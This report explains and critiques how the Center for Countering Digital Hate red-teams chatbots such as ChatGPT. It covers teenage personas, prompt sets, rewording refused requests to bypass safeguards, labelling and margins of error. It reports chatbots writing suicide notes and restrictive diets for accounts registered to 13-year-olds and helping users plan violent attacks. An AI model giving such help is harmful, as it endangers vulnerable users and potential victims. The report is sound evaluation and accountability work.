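# How the Center for Countering Digital Hate tests AI products, and the criticisms of its methods

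## What CCDH is and why it tests AI products

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit campaigning organisation with offices in London and Washington. It investigates harm on social media and, since 2023, in chatbots and image generators, and uses the findings to press companies and governments for change. In a typical AI test, staff pose as an ordinary user, often a 13-year-old, send a product a prepared set of questions on subjects such as self-harm or drugs, and count the answers they judge harmful. The resulting percentages appear in news stories, testimony to lawmakers and, by CCDH's account, lawsuits against the companies concerned.

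The organisation began in London in October 2018 as a company called Brixton Endeavours Limited, took the name CCDH in August 2019 and registered a US non-profit in 2021. Its founder, Imran Ahmed, a British citizen who lives in Washington, runs both the British and the American body. In 2016 a far-right extremist murdered Ahmed's colleague Jo Cox, a British member of parliament. CCDH says in a press release, summarised in Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026), that her death helped to form the conviction behind the organisation. CCDH signed the release as the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", a name it has used in press releases and on its Bluesky account since late November 2026. The change looks recent, because its website still used "Hate" in October.

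Philanthropic trusts and members of the public fund CCDH, according to its *About* page. In 2020 the BBC named three of the trusts: the Pears Foundation, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Barrow Cadbury Trust. CCDH's stated goal is to "increase the economic and reputational costs for the platforms" that facilitate online harm, which it pursues by publishing research, rallying the public and advertisers, and lobbying. Since 2022 it has asked lawmakers for rules under the label STAR: safety by design, transparency, accountability to democratic and independent bodies, and responsibility for companies and their senior executives. The chatbot tests bear most directly on safety by design, which means that a product should be safe before the public gets it.

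### From TikTok accounts to chatbots

CCDH developed the method on social media. For a study of TikTok published in December 2022, researchers opened accounts that gave the user's age as 13 and recorded what the algorithm recommended. *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (Better Internet for Kids, 2026) records a May 2026 talk in which a CCDH official told European online-safety educators that one such account, in a girl's name, received suicide content within 2.6 minutes, before the researchers had set any preferences. Outsiders do not know what TikTok shows real 13-year-olds, so they have to open an account as an invented child to see a child's feed.

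Chatbot conversations are even more private, and from 2023 CCDH applied the same approach to them. A video feed shows content whether or not the account holder asks for it, but a chatbot responds to what someone types. The researchers therefore had to write the questions, and the results depended on which questions they wrote.

In this report, a persona is an invented user whose age, location and problem the researchers adopt. Core prompts are the questions or requests that they write before the test and send to every product or model in it. They then read the answers, labelling a response harmful if they judge that it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and a refusal if the model declines to give what the persona asked for. The harm rate is the share of scored responses labelled harmful. In *Safety Not Found*, the report of November 2026, CCDH sent ChatGPT 120 prompts from accounts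 registered to 13-year-olds and labelled 41% of the answers (about 49) harmful, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

Researchers can test a model through either its chat interface or its API. The chat interface is the app or website that the public uses, where the company has added its own instructions and safeguards. The API lets software developers connect their own programs to the model, so a tester can send hundreds of prompts automatically. It may lack some of the chat interface's safeguards, so a harm rate measured through the API may differ from what a teenager using the app would encounter.

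CCDH's tests closely resemble red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A harm rate of 41% means that 41% of the answers to CCDH's chosen prompts were harmful by CCDH's standard. This is different from prevalence, which is how often something happens in real use. Most teenagers' conversations are about something else, so the 41% is not the share of their conversations that produce harmful answers.

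This distinction arose in a dispute over CCDH's work before it tested any chatbot. In 2021, CCDH attributed 65% of anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people, whom it called the "Disinformation Dozen". Meta, which owns Facebook, complained that CCDH had not clearly explained how it surveyed the posts, and said the twelve accounted for only about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. The figures could both be right, because CCDH measured the twelve's share of anti-vaccine content, while Meta measured their share of views of all vaccine-related content, including posts that encouraged vaccination. Meta still removed or penalised content linked to all twelve.

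### The AI reports, 2023 to 2026

CCDH's early tests show how its method developed, though the companies have since replaced the models involved several times. In its August 2023 test on eating disorders, CCDH gave 20 prompts to each of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI) and labelled 23% of the answers harmful. When it repeated the prompts with wording meant to bypass the safeguards, the share rose to 67%. Three image generators, also given 20 prompts each, produced harmful pictures 32% of the time. The headline figure of 41% combined all three rounds.

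In 2024, a year of elections in the United States, Britain and the European Union, CCDH turned to political deception. It asked four image generators for pictures that would support false claims about candidates or voting. Two months later it asked six voice-cloning tools to imitate well-known politicians saying things they had never said. The researchers counted misleading pictures and convincing recordings, so "harm" had a different meaning than in the tests about eating disorders.

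The main AI reports, in order:

- August 2023, *AI and Eating Disorders*: six chatbots and image generators, 180 prompts, 41% harmful.
- March 2024, *Fake Image Factories*: four image generators, 160 prompts, 41% producing election disinformation.
- May 2024, *Attack of the Voice Clones*: six voice-cloning tools, 240 attempts, 80% convincing.
- August 2025, *Fake Friend*: ChatGPT, 60 prompts sent repeatedly to give 1,200 responses, 53% harmful.
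- October 2025, *The Illusion of AI Safety*: 120 prompts to GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, 53% harmful, against 43% for its predecessor.
- January 2026, CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026): no prompts, but a random sample of 20,000 images that xAI's Grok had made for real users, 65% sexualised.
- March 2026, *Killer Apps*: ten chatbots, eight of which helped a persona to plan a violent attack.
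- November 2026, *Safety Not Found*: ChatGPT, 120 prompts, 41% harmful, and 82% once researchers had retried the prompts that first drew a safe answer.

The figure of 41% appears three times, but this doesn't show that nothing improved between 2023 and 2026, because the tests were different. The 2023 figure combines plain and disguised prompts, and text and pictures. The 2024 figure is about elections, and the 2026 figure covers only the first, undisguised attempt on a single product. Only *The Illusion of AI Safety* compared an older and a newer model on the same questions.

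### How lawmakers and courts use the results

In October 2026 Ahmed testified before the New York City Council in support of AI safety measures, alongside representatives of large technology companies. According to CCDH's account, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the evidence consisted of two results: CCDH's testing found that a new model OpenAI had called safer was worse, and eight in ten chatbots had helped to plan violent attacks. These results are useful to a legislator largely because each can be stated in one sentence.

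The tests have also come up in litigation. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. CCDH says its *Fake Friend* research is helping the state's case (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026), though it is not a neutral judge of how much weight the research carries. The same month, Virginia and Oregon announced suits against the companies behind Grok over sexualised images, and CCDH says both attorneys general cited its work.

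European regulators have also heard from CCDH. At the May 2026 meeting, it called for the largest standalone chatbots to be designated "very large online search engines" under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that places extra duties on the biggest online services. By September ChatGPT had that designation, and CCDH held a webinar on what should follow. CCDH's invitation, *Regulating ChatGPT under the DSA* (2026), lists a presentation of its chatbot research and a panel with representatives of the European Commission, which enforces the law. The panel shows that Commission representatives were willing to appear publicly with CCDH, but the sequence of events does not show that CCDH brought about the designation.

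### The tester as campaigner

This activity feeds a long-standing objection to CCDH, that it tests AI products while campaigning for a cause. Alarming numbers help it win attention, donations and laws, and it uses them for those purposes. Its petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk* cites the test results, and its press release about the New York testimony ended with an appeal for money. When CCDH promoted *Safety Not Found* on Bluesky, it told readers that ChatGPT had given dangerous advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses" and urged them to lobby Congress. It did not mention the 41% rate from the first attempt.

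Some critics also see a party-political cause. In *The Fraud*, the writer Paul Holden traces CCDH's early resources to Labour Together, a group that Holden describes as a means of replacing Jeremy Corbyn as leader of Britain's Labour Party. Morgan McSweeney, one of CCDH's first directors, later became chief of staff to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. In August 2023, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, demanded CCDH's communications with the government and with social media companies to find out whether officials had colluded with outside groups in censorship. CCDH says it is non-partisan and denied taking any US government money.

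Two disputes have gone to court, and neither is about an AI test. The first began in July 2023, when X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, sued CCDH over its research on hate speech there. X accused CCDH of falsely claiming that statistics showed the platform was overwhelmed by harmful content. But X's legal claims were mostly about how CCDH had obtained data, and it did not sue for defamation. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The ruling was a clear win for CCDH, but Breyer did not need to decide whether its statistics were sound. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the following month.

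The second dispute is with the US government. On 23 December 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa bans on Ahmed and others whom the State Department accused of censorship, and spoke of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms". Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so he faced possible deportation. Two days later a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him, according to Yang (2025) in *Judge Blocks Trump Admin From Deporting Activist Under Visa Ban*. On 8 September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's suit, according to Singh and Raymond (2026) in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*. Preska held that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals ruling left the court without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the restraining order in force for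 five more business days to allow an appeal, and CCDH asked for longer. Four weeks after the dismissal, CCDH reported on Ahmed's testimony in New York.

CCDH answers the charge of censorship by saying that it publishes research and argues for laws, and that the US Constitution protects both. Sarah K (2026) quotes Ahmed in *We will not be silenced*, a post on CCDH's blog: "Transparency and accountability are not censorship." The post also quotes the order in which Preska observed that the government had invoked freedom of expression against Ahmed's advocacy "without a hint of irony".

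None of this settles whether a given test is sound. A harm rate depends on prompts, accounts, answers and labels, which CCDH's critics and supporters can both examine. Meta's 2021 objection would have been just as strong against a university study. The companies also have an interest in the results, since they sell the products being tested. And CCDH does report some results that don't obviously help its cause. At the May 2026 meeting, its official said that Anthropic's Claude had refused most of the questions in *Killer Apps*, and that an update of the research on social media was finding some improvement.

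Motive is still a reason to look more closely at the choices a tester makes. In the Bluesky post, CCDH chose which number to promote, but readers can find the other figure in the report. The choice of prompts is harder to check from outside, because even when CCDH publishes its questions, readers can't see any that it tried and dropped.

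## Posing as a young user: personas, prompts and access to the model

CCDH printed all 60 prompts that it counted in *Fake Friend*, its August 2025 test of ChatGPT, so readers can examine its choices. The test combines two experiments. In the first, researchers posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT in its chat interface, and the alarming conversations that CCDH quotes come from these chats. In the second, they sent the same prompts to the model through the API, and the headline figure of 53% comes from those responses.

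### Three invented teenagers

The researchers created three American personas, all aged 13. Bridget is depressed and has suicidal thoughts, Sophie is fixated on losing weight, and Brad wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. CCDH based them on research and reporting about some of the most severe harms that vulnerable teenagers face online, and did not intend them to represent the average ChatGPT user. Each had a free account with a registered age of 13, a US location and the default settings, except that the researchers switched off the option that lets OpenAI train its models on a user's conversations.

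OpenAI's terms said that users had to be at least 13 and that those under 18 needed a parent's permission. But when the researchers opened the accounts, ChatGPT did not verify the birth dates they entered or require evidence of parental consent.

For each persona, the researchers wrote 20 core prompts, then recorded the screen as they worked through them for up to two hours. ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do something more, and the researchers accepted when they thought this could lead to new harmful content. If ChatGPT refused a core prompt, they reworded it and tried again. CCDH says simple rewording was enough to get a harmful answer.

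Two minutes after registration, ChatGPT had given Bridget advice about self-harm and Brad a plan for getting drunk. It gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet after 20 minutes and wrote suicide notes for Bridget after 72. CCDH put these times at the top of its publicity, but they depend partly on when the script called for each request. The 72 minutes may only mean that the request for the notes came late in the conversation. The two-minute results are more informative because they left little time for a user to get past the model's safeguards through repeated requests.

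This half of the study is red-teaming, since the researchers chose which offers to take up and kept going after refusals. It shows that someone using an account registered to a 13-year-old could obtain this material, some of it with little effort. A real teenager might have ignored the offers or stopped at the first refusal, but the offers did come from the model. When the researchers later ran the prompts through the API, 297 of the 638 harmful responses (47%) contained a suggestion for continuing, and some of these suggestions encouraged the user to go further into the harmful topic.

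### The same prompts through the API

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single conversation is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. CCDH therefore sent each of the 60 core prompts to the API 20 times. It chose the model chatgpt-4o-latest to match the one in the app as closely as possible. It set the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary, to 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

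In its appendix on method, CCDH describes sending only the prompts, and mentions no stated age, persona or earlier conversation. One of the 60 prompts refers to a 13-year-old, and eight others mention school, parents or being underage, from which the model might have inferred that the user was young. Most of the rest could have come from an adult. The 53% figure therefore mostly measures how ChatGPT responded when it had not been told the user's age. It might refuse more often if it had been told that the user was 13.

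The researchers repeated the prompts through the API without the teenage personas, but CCDH's summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), is unclear about this. After describing the conversations of the three personas, Bridget, Sophie and Brad, CCDH wrote that "we repeated each test 20 times using the API". A reader could easily take this to mean that each persona's conversation was repeated 20 times.

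### Are the prompts representative?

One criticism of the test is that few teenagers would ask these questions. CCDH says the prompts reflect the known interests and behaviour of teenagers who have the same problems as each persona. For Bridget's prompts, the researchers drew on self-harm forums and earlier studies, including CCDH's own work on TikTok.

The resulting prompts vary widely. Some are direct questions about ways to die or how to hide an eating disorder. Several are requests for a poem or social media post about self-harm in the style of a particular online community. A few are mild health questions, such as which foods relieve stress or whether steroids make people taller, and a sensible answer to one of these could help a teenager.

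Nobody has shown that teenagers ask questions like these in roughly these proportions. Two findings from Common Sense Media are good evidence that many teenagers consult chatbots, but neither measures how many ask about overdoses. In a poll that CCDH cites, 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion, a category that included ChatGPT. Education Week (2025) reports that 18% of teenagers in the organisation's research said they talk to chatbots because they "give advice".

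The mix of prompts also has a large effect on the result, as some arithmetic with CCDH's own numbers shows. It found that 36 of the 60 prompts drew at least one harmful response in 20 attempts. The other 24 therefore drew none, and all 638 harmful responses came from the 720 attempts with those 36 prompts, a rate of 89%. On average, a prompt that could produce a harmful answer did so about 18 times out of 20. If CCDH had swapped ten such prompts for ten mild ones that never failed, the overall rate would have been about 38%. Ten swaps in the other direction would have raised it to about 68%. ChatGPT would have been the same in each case. (The clustering also makes the sampling error larger than 1,200 separate responses would suggest.)

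In the foreword to *Fake Friend*, CCDH's Imran Ahmed anticipated that technology executives would dismiss the results as "rare misuse", and answered that they were "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". An answer that comes back 18 times in 20 is reproducible, and the two-minute results support "easy to elicit". But repeating a prompt 20 times doesn't show how rare such misuse is.

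A second criticism is that much of this information is available from any search engine. Ahmed agrees, but says a chatbot's answer is worse because "it's synthesized into a bespoke plan for the individual", according to Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens*. Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Education Week that a chatbot can also give the information in an encouraging tone. Ahmed's argument fits the persona conversations well, since ChatGPT wrote Bridget separate notes for her parents, siblings and friends, which no search engine would have done. It fits the API test less well, because a single question with no earlier conversation gives the model very little to base a personalised answer on.

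### What news organisations found

The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the persona conversations. Its reporters found that ChatGPT often gave warnings but also offered detailed, personalised guidance, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. The three conversations lasted up to two hours each, so the reporters saw at least half of the material. Their review helps confirm that CCDH described its conversations fairly, but it is not a replication, because CCDH's staff had steered the exchanges the reporters read.

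KIRO Newsradio, a Seattle station, put its own questions to ChatGPT and "confirmed some of the watchdog group's claims", according to KIRO 7's *Tech Talk*. Using its own questions made this check more independent than the AP's. The result supports the claim that people outside CCDH could get similar answers, but "some" is too vague to support any particular harm rate.

After viewing the report, OpenAI said that work was continuing on how ChatGPT could "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations". It did not call the conversations unrealistic in the response that Newser quotes.

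### Does the API give a fair picture of ChatGPT?

When CCDH published its GPT-5 comparison in October 2025, OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API, which lacks safeguards found in ChatGPT. If so, the published rates of harmful responses could be higher than what a teenager using the app would see.

*Fake Friend* partly tests this, because it used the same 60 prompts in the chat interface and through the API. In the interface, 45 prompts (75%) led to a harmful answer, while 36 (60%) did so at least once through the API. If ChatGPT's extra safeguards made a large difference, the interface should have produced fewer harmful answers than the API. CCDH suggests that OpenAI's additional instructions in the interface may make the model more compliant with users' requests.

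These two figures are not directly comparable, because each prompt was sent through the API 20 times and needed only one harmful answer to be among the 36. With one attempt per prompt, the API would have given about 32 harmful answers on average (53% of 60), which widens the gap between the two routes.

Other differences could explain the gap even if the interface is not at fault. The researchers reworded refused requests in the interface, and some of the 45 harmful answers may have come only after rewording. They also asked their questions in one long conversation. Torney told Education Week that the longer a single chat runs, the harder it becomes for the company to impose guardrails. A prompt that drew a harmful answer 40 minutes into Bridget's conversation might have drawn a refusal as an opening question.

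CCDH has shown that the chat interface's safeguards did not prevent dangerous answers in the summer of 2025, because three accounts registered to 13-year-olds still received such answers. It has not shown that the interface is less safe than the API. OpenAI's objection is stronger against a study that used only the API, and stronger still once the company had added new protections to the app. To answer the objection properly, CCDH needed to test teenagers' accounts in the chat interface and count first answers separately from answers to reworded prompts, which it did in October 2026.

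### Out of date on publication

By then the original results were also old. CCDH ran the *Fake Friend* tests in July 2025 and published them on 6 August. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default model, so within days most users were talking to a different model from the one CCDH had tested. The finding about parental controls was out of date by October, when OpenAI (2025) described a system under which parents "may be notified" in rare cases of possible serious self-harm.

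A parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT today should therefore give the 53% figure little weight. It is still as good as it ever was as evidence of what OpenAI was offering teenagers in July 2025, which is the kind of evidence a lawsuit about past conduct needs. Any outside test of a product that changes this often will soon be out of date, whoever runs it, and the practical remedy is to repeat the test.

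CCDH has posed as a young user several times, including in the GPT-5 comparison. In a follow-up in autumn 2025, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, it used a similar method and then reported harmful content to OpenAI. CCDH says nearly all of these reports went unanswered.

### The 2026 retest

*Safety Not Found*, which CCDH announced on 23 November 2026, corrects several weaknesses of the earlier design. The blogger Markus Brinsa describes the method in detail in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (2026). From 13 to 16 October, researchers used four free ChatGPT accounts, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, all registered to 13-year-olds. They asked the same 30 questions from each account, ten on each of the three themes from *Fake Friend*. They started a new conversation for each question so that earlier messages could not influence the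 answer.

The 41% harm rate for first answers (49 of 120) is much harder to dismiss than the 53% rate, because it comes from the product that teenagers use, on accounts that gave the user's age, before CCDH reworded any questions. CCDH had changed both the questions and how it accessed the model, so the difference does not show that ChatGPT improved by 12 percentage points in a year.

The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 answers they had judged safe, rewording the request. ChatGPT eventually gave a harmful answer in 49 of these tests, or 69%, which brought the total of harmful answers to 98 of 120, or 82%. Tech Times UK reports that one reworded request produced a farewell note to parents in 57 seconds.

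The 82% figure may be slightly low, because OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through and the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe. The techniques were simple, as CCDH says, but a researcher who knows them and has 20 minutes for each question is probably more persistent than most teenagers. The 41% figure is therefore the better guide to what happens when a young person just asks.

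According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and argued that CCDH does not apply its method consistently across AI products. *Safety Not Found* covers only ChatGPT, so it gives no reason to think that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors, but this does not affect its findings about how ChatGPT answered.

### The missing alerts

The retest also covered OpenAI's parental alerts. The researchers linked each teenager's account to a parent's account in the same country at least a day before the questions began. The British and Irish parents each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent later received a second warning, saying that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days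 after the tests ended.

CCDH said that ChatGPT had failed to notify parents "in almost all cases", according to Newsroom America. This is accurate if each of the 120 tests counts as a case, since there were only three alerts. If each family counts as a case, ChatGPT notified parents at least once in two of the four.

How bad this is depends on what OpenAI promised. In 2025 it told parents to expect notifications only in rare cases, after its system and trained reviewers had detected possible signs of serious self-harm. By that description, one alert might reasonably cover a series of questions about suicide, and sending no alerts about drugs might not break any promise. The lack of alerts in the United States and Canada is harder to defend, because accounts there asked the same questions that triggered alerts in Britain and Ireland. The lack of alerts about eating disorders is also harder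 to defend, because Brinsa writes that the system is supposed to look for signs of those too.

CCDH may have received no alerts because its accounts were new. Common Sense Media's testers also received none on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), but Brinsa reports that they did receive some on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If OpenAI's system needs that much history before it warns anyone, CCDH's test understates how well the alerts work for long-standing users, though it would still be a fair test for families that have just turned them on.

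## Labelling answers as harmful and reading the percentages

For *Fake Friend*, researchers read all 1,200 API responses and labelled each one harmful or not harmful. They separately recorded whether harmful responses included a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and the team settled any disagreements after discussing them with a third, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's published methodology.

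Having people read every answer is slow but strengthens the test. However, CCDH does not report how often the first two researchers disagreed. Academics who label text usually publish a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two people would reach by chance. If two readers each call half the answers harmful, they would agree about half the time by chance. Agreement on 90% of answers would then give a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether other careful readers would label the answers the same way. CCDH also does not say whether the second researcher labelled the answers afresh or reviewed the first one's decisions, which would be a weaker check. A net change of 12 labels would move the harm rate by one percentage point.

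### What a yes-or-no label hides

CCDH did not grade harmful responses by severity. Its examples of harmful API responses include lists of very low-calorie meals, of mood-lifting drugs and of things people use to injure themselves. Each counted as one of the 638 harmful responses, as a detailed suicide plan would have.

This makes the results for the three themes hard to interpret. The harm rate was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT may have been most careful about suicide and self-harm, the most serious subject. Or the researchers may have been quicker to label answers about food as harmful, since what looks like ordinary diet advice can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

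CCDH also labels harmful answers the same way whether or not they include a warning. The Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, noted that ChatGPT frequently shared helpful information such as a crisis hotline. CCDH holds that a warning does not cancel what follows it. That is surely right for instructions on self-harm, but less obvious for a question about the effects of a drug, where safety advice may be the most useful part of the answer. CCDH recorded the warnings, but its table of results shows only harmful and non-harmful responses.

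The non-harmful responses also mix refusals with any sensible answers to the milder prompts. A chatbot that refused all 60 prompts would have a harm rate of 0%, even though it had turned away a teenager who asked which foods relieve stress. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless or useful request, and CCDH's harm rate cannot detect it.

### *Killer Apps*

*Killer Apps*, which CCDH published in March 2026, used more than one label for answers. CCDH and CNN's investigative unit tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers posed as users in the United States and Ireland who were planning school attacks, assassinations of politicians, or bombings of synagogues and political parties.

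In each of 18 scenarios, the researchers first sent two messages that signalled violent intent. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the prompts included racist cues, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men who resent women. The researchers then made two requests for practical help and scored only those two answers. They ran every scenario twice, which gave 72 scored responses per chatbot and 720 in all.

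The researchers used each platform's minimum age, which was 18 on four of the ten, but news reports often got the ages wrong. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* described the accounts as belonging to 13-year-old boys. Better Internet for Kids' notes on CCDH's own May 2026 talk also give the age as 13. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* more accurately described the profiles as "including those of minors". The error matters because a company can fairly be expected to treat a declared 13-year-old more cautiously than an adult.

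Perplexity assisted the supposed attacker in all its responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to the key findings reproduced in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. ChatGPT assisted in 61%. Only Claude and My AI usually refused, in 68% and 54% of responses respectively. Across all ten chatbots, 75.8% of responses gave assistance and 18.9% were refusals, according to AI Productivity's *Study*.

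Converting these percentages into counts shows how uneven the refusals were. Claude and My AI supplied 88 of the roughly 136 refusals, while the other eight chatbots refused about 48 of 576 requests, or 8%. Claude and My AI, the two chatbots outside the "8 in 10", also helped in some cases. They gave 56 responses that were not refusals, but only about 38 responses in the whole test were neither assistance nor refusal, so at least 18 of the 56 must have counted as assistance.

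CCDH measured discouragement separately. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* defines this as recognising violent intent and warning the user about safety, morality or the law. Claude did this in 76% of its responses, while the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* gives an average of 12% for all ten chatbots. Without Claude, the average falls to about 5%. Claude discouraged the user more often than it refused, so at least six of its responses warned against violence without refusing outright, a distinction that a yes-or-no label would not have recorded.

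The quality of the labelling has some outside support. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the dpsorg team, which was building its own test of how chatbots handle radicalisation, credited *Killer Apps* with "extensive expert validation and human annotation" and said it had learned from the approach.

### Does a public address count as help?

OpenAI objected that it was misleading to count public addresses and maps alongside advice about weapons. Anyone can find a politician's office or a school's campus map online, and most people who ask for one have an innocent reason.

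How much of ChatGPT's score this objection explains depends on the mix of requests. In an example described by Gizmodo, one of the two scored requests concerned a location and the other a weapon. If every scenario followed that pattern, a chatbot that supplied every location and refused every question about weapons would score 50%. That seems high for a chatbot that gave no advice on weapons, so OpenAI has a point about the scale. ChatGPT scored 61%, or about 44 of 72 responses. Even if it answered all 36 requests about locations, at least eight of its answers about weapons must also have counted as assistance. The objection could therefore account for most of ChatGPT's score, but not all of it. It could explain much less of Meta AI's score, because Meta AI must have helped with at least 34 of the 36 requests about weapons.

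CCDH argues that a request should be judged by the conversation before it. A receptionist will give an office address to almost any caller, but not to one who has just talked about shooting the person who works there. LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* quotes Ahmed as saying that the requests should have met "an immediate and total refusal". On this view, it doesn't matter that the address is public, because the test is whether the chatbot detected what the user wanted it for.

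This is the better argument, provided that the opening messages were clear enough. Claude's results suggest that they were. CNN observed that only Claude consistently "connected the dots across a conversation", in the words of Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence*. But Claude may just be wary of questions about weapons, whoever asks. Repeating the two requests without the violent opening would test this. A model that still refused would be showing general caution rather than responding to the context.

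Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, objected that its platform carries "prominent disclaimers" and that the conversations are fictional, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. A scorer who ignores the fictional setting may indeed count a villain's dialogue as advice. But a disclaimer is a weak defence when the user has been talking about a real target, and CCDH's most serious finding about Character.AI was that in seven cases it encouraged the user to commit violence, including against real public figures.

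The other companies mostly answered that their products had changed. Meta told CNN that it had put in a "fix", and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, MobileSyrup reports. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. If these changes worked, some of the scores were already out of date when CCDH published them. The scores are still useful for comparing the ten products as they stood in late 2025, and the gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. ChatGPT's place among the "8 in 10" is less certain. Its score of 61% is based on 72 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points even if every response is independent, so its range just includes the 50% cutoff for that group.

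### How precise is 53%?

CCDH published no margin of error for *Fake Friend*, but readers can calculate one from its figures. For a percentage *p* from *n* independent answers, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.53 and *n* = 1,200, the margin is about 3 percentage points.

The 1,200 answers were not independent, since the harmful ones all came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which produced harmful answers 89% of the time on average. Once a prompt has produced several harmful answers, a researcher learns very little from another about how ChatGPT would handle a different question.

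To estimate the rate for other questions of the same kind, it makes more sense to treat the 60 prompts as the sample. If each of the 36 had a harm rate of exactly 89% and the other 24 had a rate of zero, the standard deviation between prompts would be about 0.43. Dividing that by √60 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 11 points, or a range from about 42% to 64%. Any variation among the 36 prompts would increase the margin, up to about 13 points. The 1,200 answers therefore give an estimate no more precise than about 80 independent answers would.

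The margin shrinks to less than 2 points if the aim is only to predict the result of sending the same 60 prompts to the same model again. *Fake Friend* therefore gives a very precise measure of how ChatGPT responds to those prompts, but only a rough one of how it responds to similar prompts. Even the 11-point margin assumes that the prompts are a random sample of some larger set of questions, which they are not, because CCDH's researchers wrote them.

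The same reasoning applies to *Safety Not Found*, where researchers asked 30 questions from each of four accounts. The margin of error around its 41% is about 9 points if all 120 answers are independent, but would be nearly 18 if the four accounts always received equivalent answers to the same question. The true margin is probably in between.

Ahmed says in *Fake Friend* that the harmful outputs were "statistically significant". A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference from a stated baseline. CCDH named no baseline and reported no test. If the baseline is one half, the result is significant when all 1,200 answers count as independent (*p* is about 0.03), but far from significant when the sample is the 60 prompts. If the baseline is zero, a single harmful answer is enough to make the result significant, so the phrase adds no information.

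### Was GPT-5 worse than its predecessor?

Statistical analysis matters more when comparing two models than when reporting a single harm rate. In *The Illusion of AI Safety* (October 2025), CCDH sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses (53%), according to Futurism, and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%).

The difference is 11 responses, or 9.2 percentage points. The combined harm rate is 115 out of 240, so if the two sets of answers are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points. That gives a *z* score of about 1.4 and a *p*-value of about 0.16, which means two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. Researchers conventionally require less than one in twenty to call a difference statistically significant.

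But both models received the same prompts, so a fairer test would compare their answers prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both models gave a harmful answer, or neither did, don't help show which is worse, so only the disagreements count. Suppose the models disagreed on just 11 prompts and GPT-5 gave the harmful answer every time. That would be very unlikely by chance, with a *p*-value of about 0.001. But if they disagreed on 61 prompts, with GPT-5 worse on 36 and GPT-4o on 25, the *p*-value would be back at about 0.16. Both patterns produce the same totals of 63 harmful answers for GPT-5 and 52 for GPT-4o, so the totals alone can't establish that GPT-5 was worse, though the prompt-by-prompt results might.

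CCDH's earlier work is another reason for caution. In July 2025 it measured a harm rate of 53% for chatgpt-4o-latest, a version of the older model, which is about the same as GPT-5's rate in October. According to notes published by Better Internet for Kids, the GPT-5 comparison used the questions from *Fake Friend*. If that is roughly right, CCDH's two measurements of GPT-4o differ by as much as its measurements of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The model version or the exact set of prompts may explain the difference, but it shows how easily a 10-point gap can arise.

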